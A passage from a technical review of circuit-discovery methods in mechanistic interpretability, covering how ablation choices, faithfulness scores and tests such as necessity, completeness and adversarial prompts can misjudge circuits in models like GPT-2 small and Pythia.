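Circuits from different conditions overlapped less than circuits from the same condition, but the gap was small and comparable to the variation between repeated searches. Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Yet across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another set of prompts from its condition averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its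 own set.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" and attribute it to the search. The models have redundant routes, and small differences in the prompts change which ones ACDC selects. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core lacked. The core also contained a disproportionate number of heads that attend to the previous token and, in the larger models, of induction heads, as one would expect from a mechanism for copying sequences.

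The gains in the table need some caution because they equal the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit in all five models, even though edges specific to one condition contributed almost nothing once the edges shared by three conditions were in place. Either the two groups of edges can substitute for each other almost completely, as the two heads do in the toy network, or the added set was larger than the description suggests. This uncertainty does not affect the accuracy of circuits on new prompts from the same condition.

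In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the circuits for rarer words having more edges. The asymmetry didn't appear in subject–verb agreement, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

They also transplanted the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence if the transplanted signal already contains the answer, because the transplant would then work however the model had computed it.

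A better reason to trust the negative result is that their methods can detect real differences. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt when given one cue and to produce a memorised answer when given another. Ablation had confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. In those six, the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

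The way researchers run a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this, the accuracy of the universal core rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. This test would not distinguish two circuits with the same components but different edges, and it can make a circuit that lacks essential edges look nearly complete.

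### When do differences point to an artefact?

Two different circuits can both be sufficient to produce the behaviour, but they can't both be a complete account of how the intact model produces it, because the model performs only one computation on a given prompt. The significance of the difference between the circuits depends on the role that the parts they don't share play in that computation.

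If these parts are all active in the intact model and do the same job, the circuits are partial descriptions of one redundant mechanism. This is true of the two heads in the toy network and seems to be true of the Pythia circuits. A fuller account would include all the redundant parts, and a researcher who reports only one circuit should say that others exist.

A circuit is an artefact if it relies on components, such as backup heads, that contribute only when activations in the rest of the model have been replaced. The score is measured on the ablated model, so distinguishing such a circuit from a genuine one requires checking what its components do in the intact model.

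Circuits can also differ because they were found on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits form families depending on the template. A model may well use different mechanisms for differently worded prompts, in which case each circuit could be right for its own family. A useful check is to run every circuit on the other circuits' prompts. If they all keep working, the differences in structure probably don't matter for the behaviour. If one fails, it may describe a separate mechanism or it may have overfitted its prompts.

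Differences between algorithms are more serious. If one researcher says that the XOR network computes "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and another says that it computes "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$", they disagree about its intermediate steps. This disagreement matters if the purpose is to learn how the network computes its answer, though Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter if the purpose is only to predict or control the network.

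### What a stability guarantee covers

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a method for removing unstable parts, which works with any search:

1. Delete each prompt with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$ and run the search on the rest. Do this 1,000 times.
2. For each edge, estimate how often the search includes it.
3. Certify the edge as part of the circuit if this frequency is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and as outside the circuit if it is reliably below $1-\tau$. Otherwise make no decision.
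4. Return only the edges certified as part of the circuit.

They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, a certified decision would stay the same after any $r$ changes to the set of prompts, where a change means adding, deleting or replacing one prompt and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor .$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\mathrm{del}} = 0.6$, the fraction is about 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. To cover five changes with the same $\tau$, the method has to delete nearly 89% of the prompts in each run, which is practical only with a large set.

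In GPT-2 small, the method removed many edges without reducing accuracy. On IOI, EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy, while the certified circuit needed 12.9%. On greater-than, the figures were 4% and 1%. Many of the edges EAP-IG selected were therefore both unstable and unnecessary. The certified IOI circuit is still about four times as large as the 1,041-edge version of the published circuit.

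Results for image classifiers show why accuracy and stability may not be enough to establish that a circuit is faithful. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% of images correctly, while the certified circuits averaged 94%. Circuits that do so much better than the network are not reproducing its behaviour. Anani and colleagues test each circuit on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%.

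They conclude that certified circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts". The theorem guarantees only that the same search would make the same decisions on slightly different prompts, and a search can make the same mistake every time. Suppose someone applies the method to ACDC on the two-head toy network, using a hundred copies of the prompt on which both heads output 1. ACDC drops the first head and keeps the second in practically every run, so the method certifies a circuit with half the mechanism missing. If ACDC tested the heads in the opposite order, the method would certify a circuit with only the first head.

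## Can the score itself prefer the worse circuit?

When several circuits reproduce a behaviour, researchers usually choose between them by faithfulness score. That works only if the better circuit gets the higher score. Studies of single circuits raised the first doubts about this, because they found that a circuit's score changed a good deal with the details of the test.

### How much one circuit's score can move

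Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two of them ablated in quite the same way. The studies differed in up to six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or into neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths from input to output
- which replacement values to use
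- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

The IOI circuit's published score of 87% comes from mean ablation of whole heads, with the circuit limited to certain token positions. But Wang and colleagues also specified which edges connect the heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, again respecting the token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. This matters because the edge-level test best matches the published hypothesis. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, and so did resampling instead of using means, though for edges the drop was not statistically significant.

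The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues average first and then divide, which gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On the real prompts, dividing first also gave much higher scores. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model had almost no preference between the names, so the divisor was close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors that cancel out.

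The docstring circuit was just as sensitive. Its discoverers had resampled whole heads, but at the level of edges the circuit did much better with means than with resampling, so a choice that looks minor could have changed how much they trusted it. Its score also fell when Miller and colleagues limited it to the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that important parts of its computation happen at other positions.

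A third case shows more clearly why replacement values matter. Pythia-2.8B can name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, it is right about a third of the time, which is chance level. With resampling, it is never right, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. The replacement signals therefore remove the information about the correct sport and add information that points to a wrong one.

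### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Zero ablation is appropriate if a researcher wants the IOI circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name as the next word. Mean ablation is better for studying only how the model picks the right name, given that it will output one, because it preserves what all the prompts have in common. The same circuit may therefore get two different scores that are both correct, because each ablation tests a different task.

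They illustrate this with the compiled network that computes the share of "x" tokens. An attention head uses one of its incoming edges only for the token positions. Resampling preserves these positions, so the edge is necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues searched by resampling but scored the results against the edges that are necessary under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues instead scored against the edges that are necessary under resampling, and they changed the learned mask and HISP to work on edges. All three methods, including ACDC, then recovered both compiled programs perfectly. ACDC's earlier poor results with resampling on these programs therefore came more from a mismatch between two definitions of the correct circuit than from a poor search.

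This settles only part of the question, because the intact network does use the token positions. A circuit without that edge explains well what varies between prompts but describes the mechanism incompletely. Some differences between scores also come from choices unrelated to the task, such as whether one averages before or after dividing. Methodological choices affect searches as well as scores. When Méloux and colleagues changed the ablation and one other setting, the search returned an almost entirely different circuit.

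### Defining misranking

A score that moves around would still be useful if it moved in the same way for all circuits and kept them in the right order. Geng and colleagues tested whether it does. They calculate two numbers for each circuit $S$. The first is the validation score, which depends on the form of ablation $a$:

$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in V}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right].$$

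Here $V$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $p_M$ and $p_{S,a}$ are the output probabilities of the full model and the circuit. The minus sign makes higher values better, and the best possible value is 0.

The second number, $Q(S)$, is the percentage of the circuit's top answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, even when the full model is wrong. (For greater-than, an answer counts if it is a valid year.) Geng and colleagues always use resampling for $Q$, whatever the ablation in $F$, and run every prompt with replacement signals from three different prompts, called donors.

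Take two circuits of the same size and call the one with the higher $Q$ the better circuit, $B$, and the other the worse circuit, $W$. The score misranks the pair if

$$Q(B) > Q(W)\quad\text{and}\quad F_a(W) > F_a(B).$$

A misranking does not always mean the score is wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, so its KL divergence is only 0.0008, but its top answer is wrong. Another gives them 0.90 and 0.10, so its top answer is right, but its divergence is 0.49. The second circuit does better on $Q$ and the first on $F$, and few people would say that the second imitates the model better. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ in this way. The size of the loss in $Q$ therefore matters, as well as how often misranking happens.

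### Pairs made by editing a circuit

To test the score without running a search, Geng and colleagues started from reference circuits: the published ones for IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronyms, and the known ones in ten InterpBench networks. They removed parts of each circuit at random and added the same number from outside it, replacing either a single part or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit. They usually made thirty random versions at each level. The resulting circuits were the same size but varied widely in quality. For IOI, the average $Q$ was 99.0% with one edge replaced, 66.2% with 20% replaced and 47.7% with 75% replaced.

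The table covers all 50,535 pairs of edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, scored by KL divergence. Losses are in percentage points of $Q$.

| Ablation in the score | Pairs misranked | Median loss | Pairs with a loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 2,879 | 1.00 | 333 |
| Mean | 7,824 | 3.00 | 2,968 |
| Zero | 16,234 | 14.11 | 10,607 |

With resampling, the higher-scoring circuit was worse by at least 5 points in fewer than one pair in a hundred. With zero ablation, this happened in about one pair in five. The pattern varied by task. On greater-than, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation, but on IOI it was highest with mean ablation, at 24.7%.

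The rise under mean and zero ablation is partly due to a difference between ablation methods, since $Q$ always uses resampling. If $Q$ had used zero ablation, some of the "worse" circuits might have come out better. The InterpBench networks help show which ablation to trust, because Gupta and colleagues trained them to contain a known circuit. In one of these networks, Geng and colleagues replaced three quarters of the known circuit in thirty ways. With zero ablation, all thirty replacements scored higher than the known circuit, although on average they matched only 10.8% of the network's answers and the known circuit matched 99.9%. With resampling, none of the replacements scored higher than the known circuit.

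This is the study's clearest case of the wrong circuit scoring well. It may overstate the danger for ordinary models, since Gupta and colleagues trained these networks to pass resampling tests and had already found that zero ablation disturbs them. But a similar result appeared on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Of thirty circuits with half of the published edges replaced, 26 scored higher under zero ablation than the published circuit. On average, those circuits gave a valid year 55.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the published one.

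With resampling, the score ranked the circuit with the lower $Q$ first in only 50 of 1,769 comparisons between a known circuit and an edited one across the ten networks, and the gap in $Q$ was always less than 5 points. It was less reliable when both circuits were edited. In those comparisons, 1,138 of the InterpBench misrankings involved a gap of at least 5 points. A score can therefore rank the real mechanism above the alternatives and still rank the alternatives badly, which matters when none of a researcher's candidates is the real mechanism.

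### Circuits from search methods

No researcher would propose a circuit with half its edges replaced at random, so Geng and colleagues also compared circuits that search methods had found. They ran the four search methods on all fourteen tasks and obtained 1,680 circuits, again matched in size. The table gives the misranking rates for the four language-model tasks, with the average loss in $Q$ among misranked pairs in brackets. Each pair consists of circuits found by the same method on the same task.

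| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

For the four methods together, the rates are 18.0%, 27.6% and 41.2%. Including pairs with equal $Q$ lowers these rates, because such pairs can't count as misranked. Without them, the worse circuit scored better 49% of the time with zero ablation, which is about chance, and 21% of the time with resampling.

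However, most of these errors are small. Under resampling, the median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts and three donors give 300 answers, so one answer is worth 0.33 points and the median loss is two answers. A difference that small can easily be due to chance. Suppose two circuits are equally good, and on six of the 300 answers one is right and the other wrong. If each of the six is equally likely to favour either circuit, one circuit has a 69% chance of finishing ahead by two or more. Another set of prompts might well reverse their order, and then the score would have been right.

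A rate over all pairs also differs from the risk a researcher takes by keeping the highest-scoring circuit. If the score misranks only circuits of nearly equal quality, that circuit will be almost as good as the best one available. The pairs also overlap, so one unusual circuit among thirty appears in 29 of the 435 pairs. The rates therefore describe these collections of circuits and may not be good estimates for others.

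The losses are more serious with the other two ablations. Zero ablation misranked 506 pairs, almost one in ten, with a loss of at least 5 points. The learned mask did worst here, probably because its circuits varied so much in quality that a wrong choice could lose many points. In one acronym pair misranked under zero ablation, the circuits differed by 66 points.

Changing the measure does not solve the problem. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparisons with the logit difference and the corresponding difference in probabilities. Under resampling, these two measures misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the discovered pairs, close to the 18.0% for KL divergence. Which measure misranks fewer pairs depends on the task. With zero ablation on the edited IOI circuits, the logit difference misranked 79% of pairs and the KL divergence 20%. For greater-than, the figures were 25% and 53%.

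Using all three measures as a cross-check is of limited help. In 1,354 of the 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks, counting each pair once per form of ablation, all three measures favoured the worse circuit. The loss was at least 5 points in 144 of these. The three measures all use the outputs of the same ablated runs, so anything that distorts those runs can distort all three.

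### What ablation does to the components that remain

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion, in which the remaining components receive some replaced inputs and may behave differently as a result. The score then partly measures how well a circuit works with the replacement values.

A small invented network shows how this can reverse a ranking. One component computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + c - 1)$, another computes $0.3x$, and the output is their sum. The signal $c$ comes from elsewhere in the network and is 1 on every prompt, while $x$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The clean output is therefore 1.3, most of it from the first component. The table shows the output when a circuit keeps only one component and its connection to $x$.

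| Component kept | Resampling | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + c - 1)$ | 1.0 | 0 |
| $0.3x$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With resampling, $c$ is still 1, and the first component comes closer to the full output. Zero ablation sets $c$ to 0, which silences the first component, so the minor one scores better. The ranking reverses only because $c$ changed, an input that was never in dispute.

Li and Janson (2024) made the general point before Geng and colleagues did. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two effects of ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or conflict with information from other components. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's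 output closest to normal. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so deletion is already complete, and any extra damage from using zeros, means or resampled values instead must come from spoofing.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, replacing the median head or MLP layer's output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 33.0% as much as using means and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the importance those three methods assign to a component therefore seems to be harm from the replacement. But gradient descent chooses the constants to improve the score, so a circuit tested with them may score well partly because of the constants.

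Using signals from real prompts does not guarantee a realistic state either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a layer's activations consist of two numbers and, on real prompts, always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One prompt produces (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Copying the first number from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and outside the circle. Real prompts never produce this combination, although they produce each number separately. Ablating a circuit's surroundings also combines signals from different prompts, so it can create such states.

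An unnatural state is harmless if its difference from natural states doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour in a way the intact model doesn't, as in the subspace patching example of Makelov and colleagues. Harmless and pernicious states are hard to tell apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

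### Restoring the intact model's signals

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits. In some, both circuits came from a search; in others, one was the reference circuit. They chose pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points that the score misranked on the test prompts as well as the validation prompts. Half came from language-model tasks and half from InterpBench. Resampling accounted for 50 of the misrankings, and mean and zero ablation for 25 each. The procedure for each pair was as follows:

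1. Run the full model on the clean prompt and store its signals.
2. List the components that receive at least one ablated edge, and pick some of them at random.
3. Wherever a circuit leaves out an edge into one of these components, supply the stored signal instead of the replacement value. Keep the rest of the ablation as it was.
4. Check whether the KL divergence now favours $B$ on the validation prompts. If it does, check the same selection on the test prompts.

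They first tried ten random selections with 80% of the components on the list, then ten each with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. This happened in 92 cases at the 80% level and in 60 at the 5% level. In those 60 cases, the first successful selection typically restored the inputs of a single component, with a median of 17 edges. The ranking of two circuits can evidently depend on a small part of the model around them.

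It is less certain whether context distortion caused the original error. Geng and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts per case and did not run matched random controls. Restoring 80% of the signals is a large change that might reverse many rankings, whether right or wrong. If a random selection had a 22% chance of reversing any given ranking, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in about 92% of cases, which matches the success rate at the 80% level. The test prompts rule out reversals specific to the validation prompts, but a selection that reverses a ranking for some irrelevant reason would probably do so on both sets. Applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs would show how often they make a correct ranking wrong.

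The explanation also fits some cases better than others. When the score uses zeros or means, its replacement values differ from those used for $Q$, which could change the order of two circuits. When the score uses resampling, both the score and $Q$ come from circuits with the same kind of distorted inputs. In the 50 resampling cases, the score and $Q$ disagreed even on the same test prompts, so the immediate reason must be that one compares whole probability distributions and the other only top answers. Restoration reversed 49 of these cases, but Geng and colleagues did not recalculate $Q$ with the restored signals, so the order by $Q$ might have changed as well.

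They describe their result as a failure relative to behaviour, not mechanism, so $B$ may itself be an artefact that happens to give the right answers under resampling. A near-tie in $Q$ can still matter for the same reason. Two circuits that differ by one answer in 300 may work quite differently, so choosing the wrong one could mean accepting the wrong explanation even though behaviour barely changes.

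## Which further tests can expose an artefact?

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by keeping the circuit and ablating the rest of the model. Other kinds of experiment can expose artefacts that this test misses, but none exposes them all.

| Test | Procedure | An artefact it can expose | An artefact it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit in the full model and see whether the behaviour disappears | A route that the intact model does not use | A few essential parts among many useless ones |
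| Specificity | Compare the circuit's score with those of random subgraphs of the same size | A score that almost any subgraph of that size would get | A wrong circuit that a search has fitted to the score |
| Completeness | Remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model, then compare the two | A circuit that leaves out redundant parts | Surplus parts |
| Minimality | Remove the circuit's parts one at a time | Surplus parts | Surplus parts that cancel each other out |
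| New prompts | Score the circuit on prompts that the search did not use | A circuit fitted to particular prompts | A wrong mechanism that gives the right output on all of them |

### Necessity

Suppose a search returned a version of the IOI circuit in which backup heads, rather than the name movers, copy the name. Ablating those backup heads in the full model would change little, because the name movers would still copy it, so the necessity test would correctly count against including the backup heads. But ablating the whole circuit would break the behaviour, because the circuit also contains the S-inhibition heads, which the real mechanism needs. The wrong circuit would therefore pass the necessity test unless researchers also tested its parts separately.

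A correct part can fail a test of individual parts. The name movers look almost dispensable on this test because the backup heads compensate for their loss. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between attention layers in language models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect head by head in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the model's training data. Other parts of the model compensated for the loss of many of the later heads, but ablating such a head still changed the output slightly.

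Large circuits, on the other hand, pass too easily. Suppose that a behaviour in GPT-2 small depends on 50 edges and fails without any one of them. A random selection of 1,041 edges, as many as in the published IOI circuit, is 3.2% of the graph. It includes at least one of the 50 with probability

$$1-(1-0.032)^{50}\approx 0.80,$$

so four out of five random circuits would pass. With 10% of the graph, more than 99% would. A single component can also be enough. Wang and colleagues found that disabling any one MLP layer did little harm to IOI unless it was the first, so a circuit with all the edges out of the first MLP layer would probably pass whatever else it contained. A pass therefore means less for circuits with several hundred edges, like most of those that MechRL returned.

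### Random subgraphs and stronger opponents

A random subgraph is a weak baseline. If a behaviour needs ten particular edges, a random 3.2% of the graph contains all ten with probability about $0.032^{10}\approx 10^{-15}$. Random subgraphs therefore tend to score close to zero, and almost any search that uses information about the model will beat them. Even a circuit fitted to a scrambled network would probably pass this comparison.

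*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, a recent study of how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns, uses this control. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" for one like "storm". The study ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and for each model it kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. These circuits scored 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points higher than random edges. The circuits themselves scored between 86% and 92%, so the random edges must have scored about zero.

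The study also ran the search on three sets of prompts. The Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was at least 0.8, so the search was stable across prompt sets, but the circuits it found could still be wrong.

A tougher comparison used other highly ranked edges. The study ablated the 20 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest, then those ranked 21–40, 41–60 and so on up to 200, and then 100 random sets of 20 edges from ranks 21–200. The table gives the faithfulness that remained after each ablation.

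| Model | Top 20 | Most damaging later group | Most damaging random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

The top 20 connections clearly matter more than the others, but this doesn't show how the model uses them. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer. Replacing that signal would remove much of the verb information that later layers receive, however they use it. The study also removed the top 20 and searched for a backup circuit, but the best one had a faithfulness below 0.06. This adds little, because the whole model also scored below 0.06 without those connections, so there was hardly anything to find.

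The literature suggests comparing a complete circuit with several stronger baselines of the same size. One is the set of edges with the highest attribution scores, which Khadka used to compare faithfulness. Another is the best circuit from a different search method. A third, following Geng and colleagues, is the original circuit with some of its edges replaced.

A simpler circuit based on the same hypothesis can also be a demanding baseline. Wang and colleagues built one with 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the published circuit fell 0.46 short. The simpler circuit is more faithful, so the larger one has to be justified by other criteria.

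### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed two such criteria. Write $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit, $F$ for the average logit difference, and $C\setminus K$ for the circuit after ablating a set of components $K$. The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every $K\subseteq C$. In other words, the circuit must still resemble the model after both have lost the same components. Take the toy network with two interchangeable heads and a circuit that contains only the first. If $K$ is that head, the circuit's output falls to 0, but the full model still outputs 1 because of the second head. The difference exposes the omission.

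The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. The published circuit had low incompleteness scores on these, while the simpler circuit did much worse. They then built $K$ one component at a time to make the score as high as possible. The published circuit's score reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference, and the simpler circuit did about as badly. The published circuit fails this hardest version of the test, but it is unclear what the circuit is missing, because the sets that exposed the problem mixed heads from different classes. The completeness test also cannot detect surplus parts, since a circuit that contains the whole model has an incompleteness score of 0 for every $K$.

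Minimality is meant to deal with surplus parts. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there must be some $K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$ for which the minimality score

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ allows for redundancy. Removing either head from the two-head circuit changes nothing, but once the second is gone, removing the first takes the output from 1 to 0. In the IOI circuit, every head had a minimality score of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This is a low bar, especially as Wang and colleagues could choose $K$ to suit each head.

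In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván give examples in which these definitions give odd results. In one, component A does the whole task, and two other components always output 1 and −1, which cancel. Under zero ablation, the results are as follows.

| Circuit | Performance | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes |

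Removing either constant from the full model ruins the output, so the full model counts as minimal, even though removing both makes no difference. The circuit in the middle row becomes complete if it loses a component. This is possible because $K$ can be the empty set, which makes every unfaithful circuit incomplete by definition. The result also depends on how finely one divides the model. If the two constants count as one component, the full model is no longer minimal.

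Their other example has a backup component that is inactive until another component fails. A circuit must include this backup to count as complete, and Niels and Iván think one can argue for or against that requirement. If the goal is to describe the real mechanism, the inactive backup arguably doesn't belong, so a complete circuit in this sense may contain more than that mechanism.

Removing components in groups would reveal the cancelling constants, but there are too many groups to test. The edge version of the IOI circuit has 541,320 pairs of edges, before counting larger groups. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, search for small circuits in Qwen3-1.7B and count a circuit as minimal if removing any single element stops it working. They note that this rules out a smaller working circuit inside it only if adding parts never stops a circuit working,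 which isn't always true of neural networks. The circuit with A and the two constants would pass their check.

### Criteria as hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. Each starts from a null hypothesis, which the researchers reject only if the data would be unlikely were it true. In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good:

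- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model do better than each other about equally often. If $s_C$ and $s_M$ are their scores on a random prompt, $|P(s_C>s_M)-\tfrac12|<0.1$.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit has been ablated, the rest of the model's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, in over 90% of comparisons. To obtain irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit.

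A circuit passes if the data don't refute the null hypothesis. For minimality, this must hold for every edge they test.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

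The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. But the tests are strict, and a circuit can fail them without being an artefact. Even a slight correlation can make a circuit fail the independence test, for example if the full model and the ablated one both do better with common names.

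Passing these tests is not conclusive either. A bad circuit can pass the equivalence or independence test because there is too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit could pass even if its confidence were far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones, which Shi and colleagues built from complete paths between input and output. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of the random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits did significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because even a very large random circuit will probably lack something important. If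 each edge has a 90% chance of being included, the chance that a random circuit contains all 1,041 edges of the IOI circuit is about $10^{-48}$.

The null hypothesis of the partial necessity test is that ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model.

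For IOI and greater-than, resampling the whole model did less damage than resampling the circuit alone. This is probably because a fully resampled model gives its normal output for the corrupted prompt, while a partly resampled one combines signals from two prompts, which may push its output further away. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

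### New and adversarial prompts

New prompts from the same template are a fairly easy test, which the circuit with only one of the two interchangeable heads passes whenever both heads are active. Prompts with different wording or different answers are harder. When only the sentences changed in the animacy study, GPT-2 small's circuit chose the right kind of noun 95% of the time and the full model 85%, while Qwen's circuit scored 33% and its full model 84%. When named entities also replaced the common nouns, GPT-2 small's circuit fell to 5%, although the full model still scored 86%. The other circuits scored between 17% and 52%, and their full models at least 84%. The circuits therefore seem to cover only part of what the models do with animacy.

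An average over new prompts can still hide rare failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which published circuits diverge most from the model. It paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and calculated the KL divergence for all million pairs. The last column gives the average when each corrupted prompt matches its clean prompt as in the original studies. For IOI, both prompts then mention the same place and object.

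| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair | Average with original matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The worst IOI pair combined the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with a corrupted prompt in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and then Daniel gives a drink. The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them", a sensible continuation of the corrupted prompt.

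uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free combinations on the grounds that the published mechanism doesn't depend on the place or object. But the KL divergence covers the whole output, including parts that do depend on them and that the circuit may not be meant to explain. The results with the original matching are therefore more telling. The IOI circuit's worst case was still 15.47 standard deviations above its average, a KL divergence of roughly 9. In such cases the circuit confidently repeated the subject or gave a name from the corrupted prompt. The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even on its ten worst pairs with free combinations, its top answer matched the model's.

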